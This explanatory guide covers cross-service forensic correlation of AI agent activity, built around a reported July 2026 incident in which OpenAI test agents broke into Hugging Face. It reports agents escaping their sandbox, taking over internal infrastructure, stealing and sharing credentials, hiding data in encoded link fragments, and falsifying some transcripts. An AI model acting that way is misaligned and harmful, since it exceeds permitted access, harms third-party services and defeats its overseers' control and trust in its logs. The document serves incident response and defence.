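# Correlating an AI agent's activity across independent online services during an incident

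## What each service can see, and what "the same agent" means

An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as browsing, running code or posting, without a person directing each step. It runs in software called a harness, which gives it tools, instructions and memory. An agent can act on many websites and cloud platforms within minutes, but the companies that run those services keep separate records and rarely compare them. When an agent causes trouble, each company has to work out whether the activity in its own logs is related to activity in another company's logs.

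A run is one continuous execution of an agent on one task, with its own memory and start and end times. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "instance" for nearly the same thing, defined by one user and one history of interaction, such as a single chat session. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is the person or organisation that started the agent. One company can be both, as when a developer tests its own model, but often the operator is a customer the developer knows only as an account.

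### Four log lines

Suppose, as an invented case, that an agent has a coding task and too little computing power to finish it. On a public code host it reads a file in which a programmer has left an access key by mistake. It logs in to a cloud service with that key and runs a job, then stores the output on a paste site, where anyone can publish text without an account. Finally it asks for help on a programming forum and links to the paste. The four services would hold something like this:

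| Service | Log line (times in UTC) |
|---|---|
| Code host | 14:02:11, read /rivermap/demo/config.txt, from 198.51.100.23, not signed in |
| Cloud service | 14:02:49, login accepted, key ending 7Q4F, from 203.0.113.80 |
| Paste site | 14:04:30, new paste x7Kd2, 48 KB, from 203.0.113.80, no account |
| Forum | 14:05:02, post by mlowe_dev (account one minute old), one link, from 192.0.2.14 |

Each service's own records look ordinary. Anyone may read a public file on the code host. The key used at the cloud service is valid, and programmers often log in from new addresses. Paste sites exist to take anonymous text, and new forum members post questions with links every day. The activity looks suspicious only when someone compares the records. A visitor opened a file containing the key 38 seconds before the cloud service accepted that key, and the forum link leads to the output of the cloud job.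 But the code host has no record of logins at the cloud service, and the cloud service has no record of where its customer's key was exposed.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and left the same kind of trail on a far larger scale. According to *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation by Swarm traces, the agents used a link-shortening site to create almost a million links, many of which held a fragment of code and pointed to the next link. Anyone who opened one of these fragments would have seen only a piece of encoded text.

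Investigators can link such records using indicators and behavioural fingerprints. An indicator is a recorded detail that may reveal the same actor elsewhere, such as an address, a credential or a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents). In the invented case, the key, the paste's identifier and the repeated address are all indicators. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in timing, wording or sequence of actions that helps investigators recognise an agent or a type of agent. The forum's operators might notice, for instance, that mlowe_dev registered, filled in a profile and posted within a minute, without scrolling the page.

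### Four claims in one phrase

A link is a judgement that records at two services belong together. "The same agent did both" can mean any of four things, and the right response depends on which one is meant.

The narrowest meaning of "the same agent" is that a single run produced both records, so one execution, with one memory, opened the file and then used the key. That justifies ending the session and cancelling the key, which a service can do on fairly modest evidence because these steps affect few other people and are easy to undo. They also achieve little beyond stopping that run, since the operator or the harness can start another at once. Ordinary account records are too coarse to prove that one run produced both records. Chan and colleagues point out that access tokens usually identify a user or a device, not an entity across different services, and that user accounts separate only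 the activity of different users. Two runs started by one customer can therefore look identical in token and account records.

A wider claim is that the records come from one agent group, meaning several runs that exchange information or divide work (the press often says "swarm"). One run might read the key and leave it in a shared file, where another picks it up half a minute later. Blocking the run that logged in would then let the others keep using whatever else the group has collected. Finding such a group justifies warning other services, including those that have noticed nothing, directly or through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body whose member companies exchange security information.

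A shared credential does not prove that activity came from a single run. OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion describes an agent that found 14 Hugging Face user credentials and posted them to a message board the agents had improvised, where agents in later runs could take them. A shared operator also does not prove that agents acted as a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The rest had the same operator and the same sort of assignment, but most had no known part in the incident.

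Sometimes the evidence supports only the claim that both records came from the same model and harness, which identifies a type of agent rather than an individual one. The service then has good reason to tell the developer, who can check whether the model has a fault that will show up elsewhere, but no reason to act against any particular customer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, treats a hash of the model as a "partial identifier" that groups agents of one release but cannot tell them apart.

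Behavioural fingerprints mostly have this limit too. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that logged connection details, clicks and mouse movements, and trained a classifier that distinguished six agent products from one another, from people and from traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Three of the six ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier must have told those three apart by their harnesses. The study did not test whether it could identify which customer had started a run. A model's habits can also mislead investigators about who is using it. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, gave one model the profiles of five state-linked hacking groups and found that it often settled on the same unusual technique, which none of the profiles contained. Different models don't necessarily indicate different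 groups either, since the July group contained two models.

The claim that one operator is behind both records has the most serious consequences, because legal action and demands for compensation depend on it. It requires a link to a person or company that a court would recognise. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding, which means authenticating an identity and then connecting it to an agent or its actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had earlier proposed identifiers that would connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. None of the four log lines above contains such a link or identifier.

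Proving who operated the agents doesn't establish whether the records belong to the same incident or whether the operator intended the result. In May 2026, agents in another OpenAI research workload used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion, but an investigator who matched records by operator, target and type of credential would have attributed both to the same incident. On the question of intent, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those nobody can classify. A lawyer would want to know which kind of action it was before alleging intent.

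In one episode in OpenAI's report, only one of the four claims was certainly true, that the agents had the same operator. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, built on a different internal model, found and used keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared cache. The report records no exchange between the two groups. Someone who saw only the reused keys might well have concluded that the earlier run was still going, but this was a different run.

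### Who sees what

Different parties hold the evidence for these claims. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an "observability gap" between the party that sees an agent's outward actions and the party that sees its calls to the model. In practice, the agent's operator and the host of its machine, often a cloud company, also matter.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it normally cannot see |
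|---|---|---|
| Service | Requests to its own site: address, time, account, credential, content, sometimes clicks | The agent's instructions and reasoning, the account paying for the model, activity elsewhere |
| Host of the agent's machine | The customer's account, start and stop times, network connections; files and session records if it has lawful access to the disk | The contents of most encrypted traffic, what happened at the far end |
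| Developer, if it also serves the model | The text going into and out of the model, with time, session and account | Actions outside the model, the tools, any changes the operator makes to text before sending it |
| Operator | The task, the harness and its settings, the credentials it supplied, whatever logs it keeps | The services' own records, other operators' runs |

The developer's row applies only if the developer serves the model itself. If another company serves it, that company holds the logs. If the operator runs an openly available model on its own hardware, nobody else holds any. Even a developer with complete logs has to find the right session, and Chocron and colleagues observe that an outside complaint gives it no efficient way to pick one session out of the many active at the time. A report that "someone posted a suspicious link at 14:05" is nearly useless for this. The paste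 identifier x7Kd2 is much better, because the paste site sent it back to the agent, so it probably passed through the model as text that the developer can search.

Hugging Face was in the service's position in July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had more than 17,000 recorded events and suspected a harness built for security research, but it did not know which model was involved and named no operator. Its later account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, relied on the agent's own logs from a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Such logs can be very detailed. On a machine running OpenClaw, an examiner can often follow the chain from the user's request through the agent's reasoning to each tool use.

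These inside records still deserve some suspicion. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by making one command appear in place of another, though always on a small scale. A service's own log covers less of what an agent does, but the agent does not write it. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for recording what groups of agents do, because the systems under investigation produce the evidence about themselves and, when agents from several organisations work together, no party holds the whole record.

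### How agents differ from human intruders and simple bots

Companies already know how to connect the traces left by human intruders and simple bots. A simple bot repeats a fixed routine, so a rule that catches it on one site will usually catch it on the next. A human intruder adapts slowly, and tends to keep working hours and reuse a few machines for weeks. An AI agent also adapts to what it finds, but at the speed of software.

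Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour, counting only those the company could recover. Most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). The failures matter for correlation because an agent that tries many routes can leave traces at services it did not harm, and those services have little reason to report anything.

The machines are also temporary. Hugging Face described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and OpenAI's test environment was designed to give each run its own container. Once a machine disappears, its address may pass to an unrelated customer, and many customers of a cloud provider can share one address at once. The address that the cloud service and the paste site both logged in the invented case is therefore weaker evidence of a link than it seems. Different addresses do not rule out a link. In July an agent relayed requests through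 a container that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, so a service that received one of those requests could have logged a bystander's address.

If two accounts are active at the same second on different sites, that is almost no evidence against a common operator when, as Chocron and colleagues note, one operator runs many agents at once and a single task can spawn several sessions. An investigator might still reasonably doubt that one person is typing in both accounts.

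Wording is less useful for linking activity across services than it used to be. Crude spam bots are easy to link because they post the same text everywhere, but an agent can write a new, fluent message for each forum, so a search for identical sentences will find nothing. The names agents use are also poor evidence. Agents on the July message board chose their own. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task used a variant of that name to distinguish itself from the first. METR's investigators initially thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

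## How OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating one incident

Hugging Face cut off an intruder on 13 July 2026 but took another week to learn that it had been dealing with agents launched by OpenAI. OpenAI itself learned this only on 20 July, about a day after its staff began investigating what seemed to be a separate problem on their own machines. The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials.

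The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they found a way onto it and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems. They left evidence in four places: OpenAI's research environment, Hugging Face's systems, a rented machine they used as a relay, and an account at a storage service that OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. They used the storage account as a staging account, which is an account on an outside service where agents store files, credentials or messages.

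### Day by day

The table shows what people at each company knew, which was often much less than their logs contained. It draws on OpenAI's technical report and on Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July and technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 July | Security tools raise alerts, but nobody has yet put them together | Responders are unaware of the attack |
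| 13 July | Staff cut off the intruder; the last recovered action is at 14:14 UTC | Still unaware |
| 16 July | Discloses a breach by an autonomous agent system, model unknown | Has made no connection with its own tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, a customer | Knows of the breach and asks whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Does not know who operated the agents | Gets an alert at 12:03 UTC about its own systems, traces it to ExploitGym and starts stopping the tests |
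| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials OpenAI found, and reports two further matches | Concludes that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | Has an operator for the attack | Publicly says the agents were its own |

Hugging Face had trouble connecting its own alerts before it had to connect its evidence with OpenAI's. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several layers of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their priority or combine them in time. An AI-assisted system for sorting alerts eventually connected enough of them to reveal the breach. Much of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

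Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described the attacker fairly well, except for the model. Hugging Face considered whether it was a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an openly available model with no restrictions. Both possibilities were wrong, because OpenAI was testing its own models with some safeguards switched off, and one of them was an internal prototype. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an "AI agent framework".

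OpenAI contacted Hugging Face directly on 17 July, but as a customer and possible victim asking about its own data. Hugging Face could answer that question without discussing what it knew about the attacker, and the two companies did not connect their investigations through this exchange.

The alert two days later came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI's responders would not have had this alert to follow. They traced it to an artifact from an earlier ExploitGym run, then to the staging account at Organization 1, and found Hugging Face credentials in the files they preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked, and learned from the reply that OpenAI was responsible for the attack, according to *Now we have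 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

### The three items that matched

Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked and replaced two of the credentials, which showed that the same secrets had turned up in both investigations. OpenAI's report says only that the overlap made a single incident "possible". This caution is justified because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where any other intruder could have picked them up. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials were among these or came from inside Hugging Face's systems. Credentials from inside would be much stronger evidence. Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution, so a replacement would not by itself prove a theft, but OpenAI says that Hugging Face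 had detected an attacker taking these two.

Hugging Face then reported that an OpenAI hostname had appeared in its investigation. A hostname is the readable name of a machine on a network, and this one belonged to OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, the software store from which its test agents fetched packages. The agents had also used the store to exchange messages. Of the three items, only the hostname pointed to a particular company. By itself, it proved a connection with OpenAI's systems but didn't show that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. An outsider who had also broken into OpenAI could have left the name behind, or anyone who knew it could have planted it.

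The staging account was the third match. Both companies had found the same account at an outside service that neither of them ran. It belonged to an unwitting user whose credential had leaked in a public archive of pastes, so the account's name did not identify the attackers, and more than one intruder might have used it. The account's contents were stronger evidence of a single incident, because between 9 and 13 July agents had stored material there about Hugging Face, Hugging Face's cloud systems and OpenAI's Artifactory.

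Together, these items make it very unlikely that there were two unrelated intruders. Both would have needed the same credentials and the same hijacked account, and the one at Hugging Face would also have needed a reason to leave traces of an internal OpenAI machine. The items are not fully independent, though, because OpenAI found the credentials inside the staging account. They also don't rule out a single outsider who attacked both companies. OpenAI could rule this out because it had its own records of ExploitGym runs using the account, but Hugging Face could not have done so alone, even with all three items.

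The match therefore showed that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating one incident with one operator, but not which run had taken which action. OpenAI didn't need that detail on 20 July because it could stop every ExploitGym run at once.

Most of what is public about the match comes from OpenAI, which brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an independent investigation, but it did not cover how OpenAI had investigated or responded. Its three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

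### Rebuilding the attack from recovered logs

Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail because, while shutting the intruder out, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the relay, the container that a Modal customer had left open to anyone on the internet. According to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts, analysts matched the logs to the commands that agents had run. They then compared those commands with Hugging Face's own records from its interface and from the machines that process datasets, so they could use the commands to explain effects on Hugging Face's systems.

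The analysts grouped the roughly 17,600 actions they recovered into about 6,280 clusters. The true total is probably higher, since the company retrieved only some of the relay's logs. Few victims of such an attack can expect to retrieve even that many logs, because the relay will normally belong to someone else and may disappear within hours.

The log was too long to read by hand, so Hugging Face had AI agents analyse it. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

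Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack using leading models that companies offer over the internet. This required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, including any working credentials, inside the company.

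The agents had broken up and encrypted much of what they sent, so a plain search of the logs missed most of the stolen secrets. According to noze, analysts found four times as many after they reproduced the agents' encryption key. A company that compares only a quarter of its stolen secrets with another company's list may well miss an overlap.

Security professionals have quickly adopted AI-assisted reconstruction, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists it, along with the mass replacement of credentials, among the responses that worked. However, METR's investigators had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An AI-made timeline is a good way to find the relevant records, but a person should still check the original log before telling another company that its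 systems were involved.

METR and Redwood investigated the attack from OpenAI's side. Their team spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August and had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. The investigators warn that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

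METR counted hundreds of attacking agents, while Hugging Face described "an autonomous AI agent" in its timeline. The relay probably explains much of the difference, because commands from many runs passed through one machine before they reached Hugging Face. The company had noticed a swarm of sandboxes, but it could not count the runs behind them from its position. Dividing Hugging Face's 17,600 actions by METR's 700 or so attackers would not give a useful average, because Hugging Face counted recovered commands and METR counted runs that joined the effort.

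Both sets of records show the attack peaking on 11 July and slowing the next day. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on the 11th, about 44% of the total, and 3,892 on the 12th. METR found that messages on the board also peaked on the 11th, when agents were rapidly joining the attack, and that activity dropped after many runs ended early on the 12th. Such similar patterns would be unlikely if the two investigations' separate logs recorded different events. This comparison strengthens the link the companies made on 20 July, though neither had it at the time.

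### Why the start dates differ

The published accounts give several dates for the beginning of the incident. Most of these dates are compatible because they mark different events.

| Start date (UTC) | What began |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gained control of OpenAI's package store; METR's investigation covers the period from this date |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet again after OpenAI had rebuilt the store |
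| 9 July, 02:28 | Hugging Face's recovered logs record their first action |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's production systems first gave internal data to an agent |

The duration depends on the same choice. The first and last recovered actions are about four and a half days apart, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half days. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point.

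The two companies' records still differ on when agents first ran commands on the relay. Hugging Face's recovered logs show agents doing so with full control of the machine at 04:01 on 9 July, whereas OpenAI's event list puts the first code execution there at 08:30. OpenAI's list also shows an agent posting instructions for taking over the machine at 03:32, which fits the earlier time better. OpenAI may have missed the first commands, or may be counting something narrower. An investigator who required the two companies' timestamps to agree within minutes would have wrongly rejected the link.

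Willison lists OpenAI's first contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's later report, which is closer to the records, gives 17 July.

### The warnings before July

The earliest signs on Hugging Face date from 13 May, when an agent in an OpenAI training experiment used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing protein database file. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed credentials and created the repository described earlier. Around that time a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.

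In September, CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found further activity from May, in which agents took over user accounts and probed Hugging Face for weaknesses. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *再添新线索* (2026), credits the finding to Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher who identified two compromised accounts and malformed files that agents had sent to Hugging Face's servers on 13 May. There was no evidence that the agents got in, and neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that the probing was part of the July attack. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity.

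Researchers say that, in the same month as the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI agents also flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign. People familiar with the matter, cited by 凤凰网, said that OpenAI's staff did not recognise the agents as their own until an outside safety group, Nightingale Collective, found the activity.

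On 27 June an OpenAI monitoring tool detected a machine scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, agent activity overloaded Artifactory. An alert the next day led responders to find that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and on 6 July told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

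### Whether sharing would have shortened the delay

In the weeks before 8 July, the main obstacle was inside OpenAI. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July concerned its own network, so no other company held a matching record. OpenAI's responders had already linked the strange traffic to a test in which many agents were talking to one another. But the report says that the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know of the message board or understand its significance. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes a similar judgment in its title.

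Wiedermann-Moeller seems too confident in arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the much larger incident in July if it had caught the behaviour in May. OpenAI caught agents misbehaving on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the attack still happened. Earlier detection would have helped only if someone had then kept the tests shut down or closed every route out. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. By its own estimate, a since-deployed monitor that reads models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI could have run that safeguard, too, without outside help.

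Warning Hugging Face in May that agents were looking for exposed credentials might still have helped, because it would have given the company a reason to search for them first. On 10 July, an agent collected 14 credentials from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, although nobody has said how long they had been there.

Sharing identifying details between 13 and 20 July would probably have saved several days. The disclosure of 16 July contained no hostname, account name or other searchable indicator. The timeline of 27 July also omitted or disguised such details, according to a notice on its animated version, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026). There are good reasons not to publish working credentials or a bystander's account, but sharing a list privately would have avoided most of the risk. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname.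 If Hugging Face had it before the companies spoke on 17 July, showing it to OpenAI could have established that day, three days earlier than they did, that they were investigating one incident. The attack on Hugging Face was already over, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before agents broke further into its own systems on 19 July.

OpenAI could probably have made the connection without the list. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it knew that autonomous agents had broken into a platform its own agents had used, and less than two weeks earlier its staff had dealt with agents taking over an internal server. It asked whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. If it had also asked whether the attacker came from one of its own tests and searched the message board, it would probably have found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent had posted there a week earlier.

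## Comparing identifiers: addresses, credentials, accounts and signed requests

OpenAI and Hugging Face could match credentials, a hostname and an account in July because both companies still had those records. Many services would not have them, since a web server often logs little more than an address, a time, a page and a browser name, and deletes even that within weeks. Anyone who suspects an agent should therefore copy the records before interpreting them.

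### What to keep in the first hours

Times need the most care. In the invented case of the exposed access key, the recorded times put the cloud service's acceptance of the key 38 seconds after a visitor opened the file containing it. If the code host's clock was a minute slow, the visitor opened the file after the login and could not have learned the key there. A service should record times in UTC, with fractions of a second where available, and note how far its clock was from a reference clock that day.

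It should also keep every request header. Headers are lines of text that identify the browser or program making a request and specify what it is requesting. Logs often keep only the User-Agent header, which names the browser. In 93% of the requests that Kang and colleagues recorded from AutoGen, an openly available agent framework, the User-Agent header and another header indicated different browsers, a mismatch that a log of User-Agent strings alone would not show.

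The raw text of the request headers is safer to use than a processed version. Kang and colleagues also found that almost every page request from all six agents had its headers in a new order, and suggested that the agents rearrange them as they reason. This explanation is hard to believe because the browser, not the model, normally writes the headers. The study's server was written in Go, whose standard web library does not preserve header order, so the logging may have changed the order.

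With each source address, the service should save the port number and the name of the network that held the address at the time. When several customers share an address, the port may be the only detail that lets the network's owner tell them apart. The rest of the list is shorter:

- credentials that the visitor tried, including those that failed, in a form that others can compare but nobody can use, such as a hash
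- account names, with registration times and contact details
- uploaded files and their hashes
- complete outbound links, such as the forum post's link to paste x7Kd2
- the opening message of each encrypted connection

### TLS fingerprints: JA3 and JA4

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Before encryption starts, the visitor's software sends a readable message, the ClientHello, listing the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) it supports. Different programs send different lists, so the ClientHello reveals what software the visitor was running.

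JA3, which researchers at Salesforce introduced in 2017, turns these lists into a single hash. The hash depends on the order of the entries, and in early 2023 Google made Chrome shuffle its extensions on every connection. One browser then produced a stream of different JA3 values. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, a post for the internet security company Cloudflare, explain how JA4 replaced it later that year. JA4 sorts the lists before hashing them, so shuffling has no effect, and it keeps part of the result readable. Their example from Chrome on Linux is t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862:

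| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The connection uses TCP, the older of the two common ways to carry web traffic |
| 13 | TLS version 1.3 |
| d | The visitor asked for a domain name, not a bare address |
| 15, 16 | It offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions |
| h2 | It wants to use HTTP/2 |
| 8daaf6152771 | Hash of the sorted cipher suites |
| 02713d6af862 | Hash of the sorted extensions, with the signature methods |

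An investigator can compare the three sections of a JA4 fingerprint separately. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes someone who scanned the internet while constantly changing the single cipher suite they offered. This produced a huge number of unrelated JA3 values but changed only the middle section of the JA4, so the security company GreyNoise could follow the scanner by the other two sections.

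A JA4 match usually identifies a type of software. Go programs tend to share a fingerprint, and agents that drive an ordinary browser have the browser's fingerprint. Most of the connections that Kang and colleagues logged had fingerprints beginning with t13d1516h2, as Chrome's does. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so alike at the network level that the researchers suspected shared infrastructure.

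The clearest TLS difference observed among the six agents was the order of their cipher suites, which split them into two groups. This order probably reflected the machine's processor rather than the agent. JA4 discards the order when it sorts the list, so a service that saves only the JA4 value cannot recover it. Cassar, writing for the security company Peakhour, recommends also keeping JA4's unhashed form, but that is normalised too. The complete ClientHello is small and worth keeping.

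Two different fingerprints can still come from the same agent, because it may browse with Chrome and then fetch a file with a short script. About 13% of the connections from Skyvern, another of the six agents, seemed to come from a second program. Fingerprints are also easy to fake, since free software can imitate any ClientHello.

### Ranking the identifiers

The table ranks identifiers by how much a match between two services usually reveals. The order is a judgement and won't hold in every case. For instance, a match on a rare fingerprint from a custom-built program can reveal more than a match on the file hash of a popular software package.

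| Identifier | What a match points to | How long it lasts | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret that was never public, or a unique decoy | Those who got it from one source | Until the owner cancels it | High: the agent gives up the access it provides |
| Staging account | Those who can log in to it | Days to months | Moderate: the agent needs a new account and must move its files |
| Unguessable link | Those who created or received it | As long as the page or the logs exist | Low for new links, but the agent cannot withdraw old ones from other companies' logs |
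| File hash | Holders of an identical file | Indefinitely | Very low: one altered byte is enough |
| Verified signature on a request | The company or platform holding the signing key | Months or years | Easy to leave out, hard to forge without the key |
| Address and port at an exact time | One customer of a network, if the network kept records | Minutes to days | Low: the agent starts another machine or uses a relay |
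| TLS fingerprint | A type of software | Until an update | Low: the agent uses another program or an imitation library |
| Account name or User-Agent string | Very little | As long as the agent likes | None |

A reused secret is strong evidence because two users would not generate the same one by chance. An Amazon cloud key includes a 40-character secret with about 64 possibilities for each character, or roughly 10^72 combinations. If the same secret turns up at two services, both users must have got it from the same source, directly or through others. The investigator then has to find out how many people could reach that source. OpenAI has not said how many could for the credentials matched in July.

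A staging account can be more informative than a credential, because it accumulates login times, files and messages from everyone who uses it, and an agent cannot abandon it without losing or moving the contents. If agents have hijacked an innocent person's account, the investigator must first separate that person's activity from the agents' activity.

An investigator can learn much less from a cloud address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how a cloud company owns the address, while an agent company rents the machine behind it and publishes the address as its own. Little connects the address to the company using it. An AI provider's address may also carry requests from thousands of customers' agents. Cloudflare warns that blocking an agent platform over one attack could shut out all its users, including people using it for ordinary tasks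 such as ordering pizza. The address is still worth sending to its owner, who may know which customer was using it at the exact time of the request.

When an agent runs on someone's own computer, its traffic comes from a home connection and looks like a person's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found six that explicitly used Chrome-like browser names together with residential or local IP addresses.

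### Decoy credentials

A service can create a strong identifier before an incident by planting a canary token. This is a decoy, such as a key, document or link, that has no legitimate use and alerts its owner when someone uses or opens it. Security teams often plant decoy cloud keys in code repositories and internal file stores. The cloud provider can record attempts to use such a key, but the key gives no access to anything valuable.

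If the programmer in the invented case had put a decoy key in the public file, the attempt at 14:02:49 would have triggered an alert to the programmer with the time, the address and usually the name of the client software. Because that key existed only in that file, the alert would have linked a visitor to the cloud service with a reader of the file at the code host, without either company sharing its logs with the other.

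The code host could go further and show each visitor a different decoy, so that an alert pointed to a single line in its log. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) used a similar method in *FP-Agent*. They gave each agent and each human participant a separate copy of their test website, at a path containing ten random characters, and the site answered no other requests. Anyone who requested a path must therefore have received it from the researchers or from the person or agent they gave it to.

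As with any shared credential, an alert does not prove that the same run read the key and tried it. Automated scanners also look for exposed keys and test them, so the alert may have nothing to do with the incident. A cautious intruder can sometimes recognise a decoy, because the public part of an Amazon key reveals which account issued it, and the account numbers of well-known decoy suppliers are public.

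Even so, decoy credentials work well against agents that collect credentials in bulk. A decoy among the 14 credentials that an agent took on 10 July might have produced an alert days before Hugging Face cut the agents off. Such an alert would also be easier to triage than most, because nobody has an innocent reason to use a decoy.

### How a signed request works

All of these methods identify an agent by something it left behind. An agent can also identify itself, by signing its requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published the general method in February 2024 as RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*. Cloudflare proposed a version for bots and agents, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. An IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026, and Meunier and Major are the editors of the current draft. It works as follows:

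1. The company hosting the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a key directory, which is a small file at a fixed location on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software assembles a text called the signature base. This contains the domain it is contacting or the full address of the page, the location of the key directory, the time, an expiry time, a hash that identifies the key, and the label "web-bot-auth".
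3. The software signs this text with the private key and adds three headers to the request. Signature carries the result, Signature-Input lists what it covers, and Signature-Agent gives the location of the key directory.
4. The service that receives the request fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the public key with the matching hash.
5. The service rebuilds the signature base from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against the key. If anyone has changed a covered part, the check fails.

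A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that directory signed the covered parts of the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that its user had permission. Two services that have verified signatures from the same directory can compare records without worrying about shared addresses, which makes signatures more useful for this than addresses or User-Agent strings.

Investigators should check what the signature covers, because Web Bot Auth doesn't require it to cover the body of a request. A signed forum post, for example, may not protect the post's text. If the signature covers only the domain, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The Web Bot Auth draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

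Companies also replace their keys and remove the old ones. A service that wants to prove months later who signed a request should therefore save the directory along with the headers.

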